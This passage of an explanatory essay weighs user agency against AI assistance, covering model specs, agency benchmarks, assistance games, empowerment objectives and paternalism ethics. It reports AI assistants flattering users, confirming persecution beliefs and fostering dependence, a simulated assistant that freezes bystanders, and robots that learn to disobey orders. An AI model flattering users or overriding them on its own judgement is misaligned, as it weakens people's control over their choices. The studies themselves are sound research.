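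OpenAI is stricter about agents. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example in which an agent books a business trip to London with a budget of $4,000 and 24 hours to finish. The agent must never exceed those limits, even if doing so would serve the user's interests. A system that maximised task performance might buy a much better itinerary for $4,050, but OpenAI's agent would have to ask first, and the user might lose the fare while deciding.

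The choice is harder when a user's own instructions conflict. For example, a user might tell the model not to let them order sweets on impulse, then later ask for a chocolate cake. Under OpenAI's rule, the model should check with the user and place the order if they confirm the exception. Thezvi argues that people should be able to bind themselves more tightly, at least by making the earlier instruction hard to undo.

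Ruth might want that too. She could tell her assistant in the morning not to write to her family for her, because she knows she will be tempted to ask it to when she is tired. If one confirmation is enough to cancel the rule, it may fail just when she needs it. But a rule she can't cancel would be a nuisance on a day when her hand hurts and her brother needs an answer. She could choose how hard the rule is to cancel, so that the assistant wouldn't have to guess whether to follow her earlier instruction or her later one.

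In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's equivalent document for its Claude models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) want Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own lives and to consider their long-term wellbeing. These aims conflict when someone relies on Claude in a way that may be bad for them. The constitution's test is whether the person would, on reflection, endorse that reliance. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, in which case it is fine for Claude to just write it.

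This test is sensible, but it requires the model to predict what a person would think on reflection. OpenAI's warning applies because the prediction could be wrong. The safest use of the prediction is to decide when to raise the question with the user.

Thezvi sees a broader difference between the two documents, with OpenAI relying more on rules and Anthropic on character. Both documents describe intended behaviour, and a model may behave differently. OpenAI said its models don't yet fully reflect the new Model Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

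### Testing whether assistants support their users' agency

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests AI assistants for six behaviours, including asking clarifying questions, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and avoiding manipulation of the user's values. The researchers used language models to write and check simulated requests and to score the assistants' answers. This let them run many tests cheaply, but the scores depend on the judgement of the scoring models.

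"HumanAgencyBench" reports low to moderate support for human agency in AI assistants, with large differences between developers and between behaviours. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation, a weakness that a single ranking would have hidden. Developers can't assume that improving one kind of support will improve the others.

An assistant can also score high while ignoring a user's wishes about control. If Ruth wants a train time and the assistant teaches her to read the timetable, it encourages learning but ignores her wish to delegate. The test measures whether assistants support a particular kind of agency, and some users will want less of it than others.

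In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million real consumer conversations with Claude, using a method designed to protect users' privacy. They looked for "disempowerment potential", or signs that the assistant might be weakening a person's control over their own beliefs, values or actions. In some conversations, the assistant enthusiastically confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In others, it gave firm moral verdicts on people it knew only from the user's account, or wrote complete personal messages that users appeared to send word for word.

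Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, or at most about 1,500 in the whole sample. The rate was substantially higher in personal areas such as relationships and lifestyle. It also rose over time, though a change in who used Claude or what they used it for could have caused this without any change in the model.

The word "potential" matters because a transcript can show that the user sent a message Claude wrote, but not whether they read it carefully and agreed with every word. Typing is slow for Ruth, so she might send a draft unchanged because it says exactly what she means. If someone who could easily write the message did the same, it might be more worrying, or it might just save them time.

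### Why users' ratings can mislead

Users gave higher approval ratings to the conversations with greater disempowerment potential than to the others. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a tension between what users prefer in the short term and what empowers them in the long term.

This matters because developers can use ratings to train models. The method resembles the choice model a robotic arm can use to learn how Ruth likes her cup delivered. Suppose Ruth has quarrelled with her brother, and an assistant could either write her whole apology or ask what she wants to tell him. If users choose the finished apology 73% of the time, the choice model scores it one point higher than the question. A system that only maximises the score will write the apology every time, including for the 27% who wanted the question. Developers can reduce this effect by combining ratings with other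 goals and limiting how far the training changes the model.

The ratings don't prove that such training caused the problem. *HumanAgencyBench* found that neither greater model capability nor training to follow instructions, including training on human feedback, consistently led to support for agency. People may also rate a conversation highly because they were grateful for any help with something personal and upsetting.

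*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) gives better evidence of cause because it reports an experiment that varied the assistant's behaviour. Participants discussed interpersonal conflicts with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. Those with the flattering model rated its responses as better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. They were also significantly less willing to act to repair the conflict.

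The flattering model's responses mentioned the other person and considered their point of view less often. The researchers suggest that this may be why participants became less willing to make up with that person. The experiment measured participants' intentions, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. But a model that always sides with the user can't help them find out whether they are right.

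If Ruth learned that the model would have agreed with her brother just as warmly, she might trust its advice much less. Her first rating would then have rested on a false belief about how good the advice was, like an exoskeleton wearer's choice of a setting that feels fine but is tiring. These ratings therefore shouldn't be treated as a considered wish for flattery. The flattery also harms her brother, who loses an apology he may have deserved.

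A developer could collect ratings again a week later, once users have seen the results of following the advice. This would cost more and fewer people would answer, but the later ratings would better measure whether the help was good.

### Choosing to delegate and drifting into it

Depending on a machine isn't bad in itself. Ruth depends on her wheelchair and would be foolish to give it up to prove a point. If an agent deals with her insurer faster and more accurately than she can, she may reasonably let it handle every letter and spend the afternoon with her friends. She has compared the alternatives, would make the same choice tomorrow, and can take the job back if the agent starts making mistakes.

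Drift is different because the user never chooses the arrangement she ends up with. She might ask for help with one difficult message to her brother, then with all her messages to him, and later ask the assistant whether she should still be angry. Each request could be sensible, so an assistant that judged them one at a time would have no reason to object. But if she had known at the start where they would lead, she might have said no.

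She may also lose the practical ability to take back control. She keeps the right to do so when she delegates, but that right is of little use if she can no longer tell when the agent is wrong. The doctors in the previous section similarly risked losing their skills, though in their case the patients would suffer for it.

The permission experiment contains a small example of drift. The testers who stopped catching dangerous commands after 50 requests had presumably never decided to trust the agent completely, but had just kept clicking yes. An engineer who reads about auto mode and then turns it on may hand over just as many decisions, but she has at least decided how much to delegate. Permission requests cover only the next command, so to get a considered answer about how much to delegate, an agent has to ask separately, preferably before the user is tired.

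## Objective functions that count both control and performance

Ruth may give a considered answer about how much she wants to do herself, but her assistive arm can act on it only if somebody turns it into numbers. That person has to decide how many extra seconds or spills to accept in order to follow her wish.

### One cup, three designs

Suppose an engineer has timed Ruth picking up a cup at five levels of help and asked her to rate her sense of agency at each, from 1 to 5. (All the numbers are invented.)

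One design is a weighted sum, which puts both measures into a single cost function:

cost = time − λ · agency

The arm uses the α that minimises the objective function. The weight λ is the number of extra seconds the engineer will accept for one more point of agency.

| α | Time (seconds) | Agency | Cost, λ = 0 | Cost, λ = 10 | Cost, λ = 25 | Cost, λ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 4.6 | 60 | 14 | −55 | −124 |
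| 0.25 | 45 | 4.2 | 45 | 3 | −60 | −123 |
| 0.5 | 34 | 3.6 | 34 | −2 | −56 | −110 |
| 0.75 | 28 | 2.7 | 28 | 1 | −39.5 | −80 |
| 1 | 25 | 2.0 | 25 | 5 | −25 | −55 |
| Lowest cost | | | α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.25 | α = 0 |

When λ is 0, only time counts and the arm does everything, and when λ is 40, Ruth does everything. The engineer doesn't need an exact value, because any λ between 6.7 and 18.3 gives α = 0.5. Lowering α from 0.75 to 0.5 adds 6 seconds and 0.9 points of agency (6.7 seconds a point), and lowering it from 0.5 to 0.25 adds 11 seconds and 0.6 points (18.3 seconds a point).

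Another design sets a minimum level of control and maximises performance above it. If agency must be at least 3, the arm can use α = 0, 0.25 or 0.5. The fastest of these is 0.5, at 34 seconds.

The engineer can also leave the cost function undefined and let Ruth tune the arm. Gopinath and colleagues give this approach a mathematical form. They write the cost of a movement as

J = h(x(t_f), t_f) + ∫ k(x, u, t) dt

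where h is a cost for where and when the movement ends, and k is a cost that builds up along the way, such as energy or time. They then decline to say what h and k are. The true cost probably includes things nobody can measure, such as satisfaction, and they argue that any approximation would make the help worse. They mention an earlier wheelchair project that did add a "discomfort" term, but its formula only suited wheelchairs. Under their approach, the engineer never needs to know why Ruth settled on a particular setting.

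### A price and a minimum come apart

All three designs could give Ruth α = 0.5 for this cup. They differ when the task changes.

Suppose Ruth wants a jar from a far shelf, so all the times in the table double, but her agency ratings stay the same. With λ at 10, the weighted sum is now 32 at α = 0.5, 29 at 0.75 and 30 at full autonomy, so the system chooses 0.75 and she loses some control. The minimum agency rating of 3 still gives her α = 0.5, although this now takes 12 seconds longer than α = 0.75 instead of 6. A weighted sum gives Ruth less control when keeping it takes enough extra time, whereas a minimum protects her control however long the task takes.

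This difference can help test which formula describes her better. Tuning the arm to 0.5 for the cup is consistent with both formulas, but if she then turns the help up for the jar, she is behaving as if she were willing to give up some control for better performance.

A weighted sum can also miss a setting that she would like. If α = 0.25 took 52 seconds instead of 45, no value of λ would select it, because either α = 0 or α = 0.5 would always score better. A minimum rating of 4 would select it. The weighted sum also relies more on the ratings, since it counts a step from 2.0 to 2.4 as worth the same number of seconds as one from 4.2 to 4.6. To set a minimum, the engineer only needs to know which ratings are high enough.

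But both formulas reward agency even when Ruth doesn't want it. On her tired evening she wants the arm to do everything, and a minimum of 3 would make her share the steering and wait nine seconds longer. The engineer could let her waive the minimum, or replace the agency term with a penalty for departing from α_u.

A designer can also reverse the rule by limiting the loss of performance and giving the user as much control as possible within that limit. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a method by Reddy and colleagues that does this one command at a time. The software changes the user's command only when that command's estimated value is worse than the best command's by more than a set margin. If Ruth's engineer applied this idea to the whole task and allowed up to 20 seconds over the fastest time, she would get α = 0.25.

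This reversed rule suits Amir, the doctor, better than a weighted sum. With any λ above zero, a large enough gain in his sense of agency could outweigh an extra wrong diagnosis. A hospital could instead require a minimum accuracy and then let him choose among the arrangements that reach it.

### Who sets the number

The performance proposal and the preference proposal now look like two values of λ. Choosing λ, even a value between those two, still requires deciding how much weight to give control relative to performance, which is what the proposals disagree about. A care home that wants breakfast finished by nine might set λ near 0, and Ruth would wait 25 seconds for her cup. A therapist who wants her to practise might set it at 40, and she would spend 60 seconds fetching the cup. Both could truthfully tell her that the arm takes account of performance and control.

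The minimum has the same problem. Raising it from 3.6 to 3.7 adds 11 seconds to every cup, and the table doesn't show whether that is worthwhile. If Ruth tunes the arm herself, she decides this, but somebody else still decides how far the dial turns, where it starts and whether she can change the setting during a meal.

### Learning the user's reward

A designer who doesn't want to choose λ could try to have the machine learn it. An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that helps someone without knowing exactly what they want. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a game between a human and a robot who both receive the same reward:

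R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the state of the world, a_H is the human's action, a_R is the robot's action, and θ represents what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot has to infer it from her actions, as in hindsight optimisation. Both try to maximise their total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

Because the robot's reward is the human's actual reward, the robot gains by learning and the human gains by teaching. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two items of stationery, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ were 0.48 and the person were working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that saw two staples would probably conclude that she strongly preferred them and make 90, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each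 and the robot infers that she is nearly indifferent, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own items but gains 3.2 on the robot's.

An assistance game can include a preference for control because the reward depends on both parties' actions. Suppose Ruth loses one point for each second she waits and gains θ points if she lifts the cup herself. The robot arm takes 30 seconds and she takes 90. If θ is 100, she scores 10 by lifting the cup herself and −30 by letting the arm do it. If θ is 0, she does better with the arm. If the arm assigns probability p to θ = 100 and the rest to θ = 0, it should leave the cup to her when 100p − 90 is greater than −30, so when p is above 0.6. If she reaches for the joystick whenever she has friends over, p should rise then.

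However, many versions of the model have a simpler reward. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines an assistance game in which the reward depends only on the current state. A cup at Ruth's lips is the same state whether she or the arm lifted it, so no value of θ can represent her wish to lift it herself, and the robot cannot learn of that wish however long it watches her. The designer could fix this by including in the state a record of who moved the cup, but would have to anticipate the need for it.

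Ruth's wishes also change between lunch and evening. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows for this with a reward that depends on both parties' actions and on preferences θ that can differ in every round. But the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before the game starts, so the model can't represent Ruth coming to enjoy steering because the arm gave her a chance to practise.

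### An assistant that builds houses

Assistance games are hard to solve because the robot has to plan under uncertainty about both the goal and the person. Until recently, researchers had mostly tried them on tiny problems with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a version of Minecraft, a block-building video game. Only the player could see the plan of a house, and there were more than 10^400 possible goals.

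The assistant used a neural network to predict the plan and the player's next action, then simulated different sequences of moves before choosing one. With a simulated player, it built about 26% of the house and cut the player's actions from 245 to 179. Sixteen real people then built a house alone and with different assistants. They needed significantly fewer actions with this assistant than alone, and rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an experienced human player. They were impressed that after they broke one or two wrong blocks, it removed similar ones.

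In this game, a correct block earns one point and an incorrect one loses a point, whoever places it. A player who would rather build the roof herself gets the same reward if the assistant builds it first. The participants were paid to build the same house five times, so they may have welcomed the help, but many people play Minecraft because they like placing blocks.

A reward that depends on who acts doesn't necessarily protect the user. In earlier attempts, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. They warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might gain reward by preventing the player from acting and then placing the blocks itself. To protect a user's wish to do part of a task herself, the reward has to increase when she does that part.

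### When the user can't correct the machine

Even if the reward is right, a robot that starts with a strong wrong belief may leave its user no way to correct it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) show this in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, where a person and a robot take turns building one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, the only sensible next move for shape A is to place a block at the side, while for shape B the side and the top are equally good.

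Suppose the person wants A and the robot gives it a probability of 0.2. She puts a block at the side. The robot assumes that she is building as if alone, so it expects this move every time if she wants A and half the time if she wants B. Bayes' rule gives:

0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33

The robot still assigns B the higher probability and finishes B. It also finishes B if she puts the block on top instead. Whenever the robot's initial probability for B is above two-thirds, nothing she does can get her shape A.

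The robot can resolve this by assuming that the user knows it is watching. Someone who wanted B could have put the block on top and removed all doubt, so a block at the side must mean A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, for a certain class of games, this reasoning reveals the person's goal in a single step. Earlier researchers had questioned whether robots should reason this way, because real users may not choose their actions to send a message. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that this reasoning makes the robot more responsive to the user even if the user isn't trying to send one.

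The same reasoning might help Ruth when she pulls back from somebody else's coffee. But the reward in the block game depends only on the finished shape, so a robot that always built the shape she wanted could still do more of the building than she would like.

### Should the robot obey?

Ruth could give an order instead of hinting. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyses a robot that can decide whether to follow orders. In each round, the human orders an action, and the robot updates its estimate of what she values and then acts. As in the choice model for comparing options, she doesn't always order the best action.

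They define the robot's autonomy advantage Δ as the extra reward it expects to earn by using its own judgement instead of following the order:

Δ = E[R(robot's choice) − R(human's order)]

They prove that for the best possible robot, Δ is never negative, and that this robot obeys every order only if the human's orders are always optimal. As it learns, it increasingly follows only her good orders. The worse her orders are, the more it eventually gains by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn from them.

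The proof requires the robot and the human to have the same reward, which must be a weighted sum of features the robot can observe. Each round must be independent, so that disobeying now doesn't affect the next situation. The robot must also have the right model of how the human chooses and what she might care about.

Suppose Ruth's robot scores each arrangement only on speed and dryness. Steering alone scores −1 on both, sharing control scores 0 on both, and full autonomy scores 1 on both. If the two weights add up to a positive number, full autonomy wins. If they add up to a negative number, steering alone wins. No weights make sharing the single best option, so the robot will never obey an order to share. (The scores come from a proof by Milli and colleagues, but the application to Ruth is invented.)

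A third feature can represent Ruth's control, with a value of 1 when she steers alone, 0.8 when she shares control with the arm and 0 when the arm does everything. If speed and dryness each have a weight of 1 and control has a weight of 5, the totals are 3, 4 and 2. Sharing has the highest total, so the objective now favours obeying Ruth.

In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot that was missing features obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than one that obeyed every order. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still learned to do as well as possible. Designers should therefore include a feature for control even if they doubt that a particular user cares about it.

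Milli and colleagues also suggest a check for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders regardless, and for each one it works out whether an estimate based on that order alone would have led it to obey. With the estimation method they recommend, the answer should nearly always be yes. If the answer is often no, the robot has probably left out something the human cares about, so it keeps obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should lean towards obedience for now.

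Another limitation is that the reward in their model depends on the state and the robot's action, not on whether the human gets her way. If Ruth minds being overruled, the true advantage of disobeying her is smaller than Δ, and could be negative even when the robot is right about the cup.

### Empowerment

Assistance games require a θ to learn, and Ruth may not know exactly what she wants. Some researchers have therefore given machines a different aim, which is to increase the user's ability to affect what happens. They call this ability empowerment, and Du and colleagues give the standard formula:

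E(s) = max I(A; S_T | s), where I = H(S_T | s) − H(S_T | A, s)

A is a sequence of the user's actions, S_T is the state after T steps, and H measures uncertainty in bits. H(S_T | s) is large if many outcomes are possible. H(S_T | A, s) is the uncertainty that remains once we know what the user did. The difference is large when many things could happen and the user's actions determine which one does. The maximum is over all the ways she could distribute her choices among the available actions.

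Suppose Ruth can push the stick in four directions, and each direction reliably brings a different object. Her empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If the arm always fetches the cup, her empowerment is 0. It is also 0 if the arm picks one of the four objects at random, because knowing which way she pushed doesn't help to predict what she gets.

Du and colleagues added this quantity to an ordinary reward, which makes another weighted sum:

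R = R_original + c · E

In the first simulation, a person on a grid was surrounded by heavy blocks that only the robot could move. When the robot inferred the person's goal from two candidates that included the true one, the person always reached it, in 2.6 steps on average. When neither candidate was the true goal, the person succeeded only 55% of the time, because the robot sometimes put a block on top of the goal. With a robot that maximised empowerment, the person always reached the goal, but took 4.8 steps on average.

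Twenty people then tried to land a simulated spacecraft with a software copilot that couldn't see the landing site. Calculating true empowerment was too slow, so the software used a substitute, the spread of positions the craft reached in ten random simulations. With this added to the copilot's reward, successful landings rose from 17% to 33%. Participants also gave higher ratings for having enough control (4.7 out of 7, compared with 3.6), but this difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions. Some said the copilot steadied the craft but gave them less control over sideways movement.

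The weight c had to be small. When Du and colleagues made it too large, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because a hovering craft can still reach many places and a landed one can't. This preserved the pilot's options but prevented the landing the pilot was attempting. An arm built this way might similarly keep Ruth's cup free to move around the table but stop it from reaching her mouth.

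Empowerment also doesn't capture her wish to lift the cup by hand. If T is 30 seconds, she can't finish the job by joystick, but four buttons that each send the arm for a different object give her 2 bits of empowerment, so the formula favours the buttons. It measures her power to decide what arrives, regardless of who carries it, so it would suit someone who wants to tell the arm what to fetch but not someone who wants to steer it.

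Newer work has made the idea practical for larger problems. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) replaces the computationally intensive calculation with learned predictions of the states that a person's current action may lead to. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies empowerment to assistants that write code. The assistant is trained to write the longest continuation whose total probability, as estimated by a language model, stays above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the next four pieces of code have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the running product is 0.9, 0.81, 0.65 and 0.39, so the assistant writes three pieces and stops. The assistant therefore writes the routine parts and leaves the important design decisions to the programmer.

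This division is sensible for most programmers, and it could suit Ruth's letters to her insurer. It works less well when the user wants to do something predictable herself. At lunch, it is easy to predict that the cup will go to Ruth's mouth, but that is the part she wants to do.

### Other people in the room

An arm that maximises only Ruth's empowerment may get in the way of her caregiver, who uses the same kitchen, because its objective doesn't include the caregiver. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant, its user and a bystander on small grids with movable boxes. They measured empowerment from what each person actually did, and compared the trained assistant with one that acted at random.

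When the assistant maximised the user's empowerment, the bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 56% of the layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. When it inferred the user's goal instead, the range was 49% to 96%. The highest figure came from an assistant that could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. The researchers suspect that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. Sometimes an assistant caused harm by doing nothing, as when it left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user had no need to go there.

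The researchers also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment. It increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals. The sum gave both people equal weight, and the researchers acknowledge that there is no correct answer about whom to favour.

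*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) defines people's power as their ability to bring about whatever they might want. It derives the rule for combining different people's power from explicit axioms instead of picking weights directly. This would let Ruth and her caregiver see what they were agreeing to, but they could still disagree about the axioms.

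## The ethical arguments for deferring to the user, and their limits

Whoever designs the objective function can give Ruth's wish to steer any weight from zero up, but needs a reason for the choice. Suppose she wants to use a joystick to steer the arm as it brings a mug of hot tea to her mouth. She spills one mug in 50, the arm alone would spill one in 500, and a spill leaves a sore patch of skin for a day or two. (These figures are invented.) Many people would let her steer, but they could have at least four reasons, some of which justify deferring to her in fewer cases than others.

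### Four reasons to let her steer

Ruth may simply know best:

1. The arm should do whatever is best for Ruth.
2. Ruth knows better than anyone else what is best for her.
3. So the arm should do what Ruth asks.

Pope lists this "best judge" argument among the four strongest standard objections to overriding people's choices for their own good. Ruth knows how much a scald would bother her and how much she enjoys carrying her own tea. But whether she knows best is a question of fact, and users sometimes can't perceive what matters. The exoskeleton wearers in an earlier section often couldn't tell whether they were using more energy.

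Another argument makes her wish part of what is good for her:

1. A person's wellbeing consists in getting what she prefers.
2. Ruth prefers carrying the mug, with the extra risk, to having the arm carry it.
3. So letting her carry it adds to her wellbeing.

In the best-judge argument, Ruth's wish is evidence about what is good for her, and that evidence can mislead. In this argument, getting her wish is itself what is good for her. The second premise has to mention the risk because she also prefers not to be scalded. If she wanted to avoid a scald more than she wanted to steer, this argument would favour letting the arm steer.

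The rights argument doesn't depend on her wellbeing at all:

1. Adults have a right to make the decisions that mainly affect themselves.
2. Who carries Ruth's tea mainly affects Ruth.
3. So other people should leave the decision to her, even if it turns out badly.

In *Paternalism*, Arneson (1998) distinguishes this argument from the practical one that a policy of overriding people does more harm than good in the long run. According to Dworkin's *Paternalism*, the philosopher John Stuart Mill used both kinds of argument. Dworkin thinks the practical kind can establish only a presumption against interference, which strong enough evidence could overcome.

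Finally, Ruth may have aims that have nothing to do with her own good. In lectures published in 1985 as *Well-being, Agency and Freedom*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen distinguished a person's wellbeing from her agency, which covers her pursuit of whatever goals and values she has. That gives a fourth argument:

1. It matters that people can pursue their own goals, even when this doesn't make them better off.
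2. Carrying the mug is one of Ruth's goals.
3. So there is a reason to let her carry it, even if she would be no better off.

Suppose Ruth spends an afternoon steering the arm through difficult tasks so that engineers can use the recordings to improve it for other people. She ends up tired and wet, and gets nothing in return. An arm designed only to protect her wellbeing would take over and ruin the recordings. Sen's concept of agency also differs from the sense of agency that researchers measure with questionnaires. If the arm secretly corrected her steering, she could still feel in control even though it had defeated her purpose.

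If a monitoring system proved better than Ruth at predicting what was good for her, the best-judge argument would fail. The arguments from rights and agency would be unaffected, but their weakness is that they leave open how much a bad result should count against her choice.

### When overriding a user is paternalistic

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines an act as paternalistic if it interferes with another person's liberty or autonomy, is done without their consent, and is done only to promote their good.

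The condition about consent covers more than interference "against their will", because someone who doesn't know about the interference has neither agreed nor objected to it. An arm that raised its share of control without telling Ruth, to keep her dry, would meet all three conditions, at least if its designer meant it to protect her.

Interference is harder to define. The encyclopedia describes a father who doubts that one of his children can manage money, so he leaves that child's share to a sibling to spend on the child's behalf. Since the child had no legal claim to the money, the father doesn't seem to have restricted anyone's liberty. A company that sells an arm with no joystick, because it thinks users are safer without one, is in a similar position. Ruth can buy a different arm, but she has much more reason to complain if her health service will pay for only that model.

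Philosophers also disagree about which interferences they would allow, and two of their distinctions are useful to designers.

Soft paternalists would interfere only to find out whether a person is acting knowingly and voluntarily. In Mill's example, someone is about to cross a damaged bridge, and we can't warn him because we don't speak his language. A soft paternalist would hold him back until he understood the danger, then let him cross if he still wanted to. Hard paternalists would sometimes stop him even if he understood the danger and wanted to cross. If Ruth wrongly believes she spills one mug in 1,000, a soft paternalist would have the arm pause and show her the true figure, then give her back the joystick if she asked.

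Weak paternalists would stop people from using means that defeat their own ends, while strong paternalists would also override the ends. Suppose Ruth has seen her figures, says staying dry matters most to her, and still insists on steering. A weak paternalist could have the system take over, because steering is a bad way to stay dry. If she instead says she would rather steer and risk a scald, she has made no mistake about the facts, and only a strong paternalist could object.

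A designer can also influence Ruth without overruling her. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call this a nudge, a change in how options are presented that makes some choices more likely without forbidding any or changing their cost much. Companies that enrol staff in a pension unless they opt out are nudging them to save. A dial on a robot arm needs a starting value, so its designer can't avoid influencing users. But a nudge is harmless only if people can easily reject it. If a user finds it tiring to turn the dial, a starting value of 0.8 may come close to making the decision for them.

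### Independence as deciding

Disabled activists in the independent living movement, which grew up in the United States in the 1960s and 1970s, made a case for deferring to the user. They argued that being independent means directing your own life, whoever does the physical work. On this view, a woman who decides what to cook, when and how is independent even if an assistant does the cooking.

Sorell and Draper's *Robot carers, ethics, and older people* (2014) makes a similar distinction in different words. It defines autonomy as choosing for yourself and acting on your choices, and independence as being able to do so without anyone else's consent, cooperation or resources. Someone who chooses a life at sea but needs a shipping company to employ him is autonomous without being independent. The activists' "independence" is closer to Sorell and Draper's "autonomy".

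This idea can favour more automation. If the owner who expected to spend 45 minutes eating a piece of fruit by joystick would rather be working, an arm that feeds him on command gives him more control over his day than one he has to steer. A designer who limited the arm's automation to protect his "independence" would take away some of that independence. If he wanted to steer, the same idea would support letting him, because the decision is his.

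Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, gives disabled people equal recognition before the law. In *General comment No. 1* (2014), the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities interprets this as requiring states to replace substitute decision-making, in which a guardian or court decides for someone, with supported decision-making, in which others help the person decide.

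The committee separates legal capacity, the power to hold and exercise rights, from mental capacity, or decision-making skill. Skill varies between people and from day to day, but the committee says that a lack of it never justifies removing someone's legal capacity. It rejects three common grounds for doing so: a certain diagnosis, a decision that would have bad consequences, and failure on a test of whether the person can understand and weigh information. It objects to such tests because authorities apply them in a discriminatory way and because nobody can reliably assess the inner workings of another person's mind.

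If nobody can establish what someone wants after serious efforts to find out, the committee says that others should act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences" rather than the person's "best interests". Suppose an elderly man can no longer communicate, and his family has to decide whether a robot or a person should feed him. A judgement of his best interests might depend on which method delivers more calories, whereas an interpretation of his will would start from how he lived. If he hated having strangers in the house, his family might choose the robot.

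The committee also says that safeguards against abuse must respect a person's right to take risks and make mistakes. This closely resembles the rights argument for letting Ruth carry her tea.

However, the general comment is addressed to governments and covers decisions with legal effect, such as signing a contract or consenting to treatment, so it applies to a joystick only by analogy. It is also the committee's reading of the treaty, and lawyers still disagree about hard cases, such as when there is serious risk or nobody can determine what the person wants. The committee has kept its position, and recently advised North Korea to abolish guardianship and every other form of substituted decision-making (compiled in International Disability Alliance, 2025).

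### Mistaken and momentary wishes

The simplest objection to deference is that people can be wrong about the facts. The usual reply is to give them the facts, as a soft paternalist would, because this removes the mistake and leaves the choice with the user. This works well for Ruth's tea, but less well when there is no time to explain or the harm can't be undone.

Sorell and Draper discuss a case from the roboticists Noel and Amanda Sharkey, in which a user tells a lifting robot to drop him from a high balcony. They argue that the robot should refuse even a fully considered request, because it normally couldn't distinguish one from a request caused by treatable depression. The robot can correct a mistaken refusal the next day, but not a mistaken drop. This reason doesn't extend to a mug of tea, where obeying by mistake leaves Ruth with a sore patch of skin.

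Wishes can also be too brief to count as decisions. If Ruth's hand jerks in a spasm, the joystick records a command she didn't intend. If she orders the arm to throw a letter from her brother into the bin, she may regret it within the hour. The arm could ignore a push that lasts a tenth of a second, or put the letter in a drawer and ask her again later. Neither safeguard requires anyone to decide what she ought to want. But the studies of prosthetic feet showed that some preferences are stable and others change with the task, so a designer shouldn't treat every change of mind as a lapse.

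A more ambitious reply is to satisfy the preferences that users would have if they were better informed. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, regard this as a partial solution. But they cite a proof that a machine can't tell from people's behaviour alone which parts reflect what they want and which are mistakes, even if it favours simpler explanations. The same behaviour could come from someone who pursues her aims imperfectly or someone who perversely acts against her own aims. If Ruth spills her tea every Tuesday, she may be overestimating her steering or may think a few spills are worth it. The arm could find out by showing her the figures and asking.

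### Wishes that have adapted to circumstances

People sometimes stop wanting what they can't have. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster illustrates this with the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Philosophers call the result an adaptive preference. If such preferences count as much as any others, a society could satisfy disabled people cheaply by teaching them to expect little.

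Suppose a caregiver has fed Ruth for ten years, and Ruth says she has no wish to hold a cup. She may mean it, but she may also have stopped thinking about it because no device she was offered could hold one. The same doubt applies to the preferences of patients who have tried only one artificial foot.

The objection can easily go too far. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues in "Disability and Adaptive Preference" (2009) that people can't dismiss a disabled person's contentment as mere adaptation without assuming that disability makes life worse, which is the point in dispute. Ruth may be content because her life is good. Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), accepts that deprivation can distort what people want, but argues that they usually remain capable of judging their own lives. She thinks outsiders should raise their doubts with the people concerned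 and work out a response with them.

A therapist can test whether Ruth's wish is a product of what was available to her by lending her an assistive arm for a month and then asking her again. If she hands it back, the therapist loses the main reason for explaining her original wish that way, and if she keeps it, nobody has had to overrule her.

The test isn't perfect. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that when someone's environment changes what she values, her new preferences may be no better informed than the old ones. Over a month with the arm, Ruth might discover that she likes steering, or the experience might cause her to like it, and it would be hard to tell which had happened. This hardly matters in her case, since she can give the arm back later if she stops liking it.

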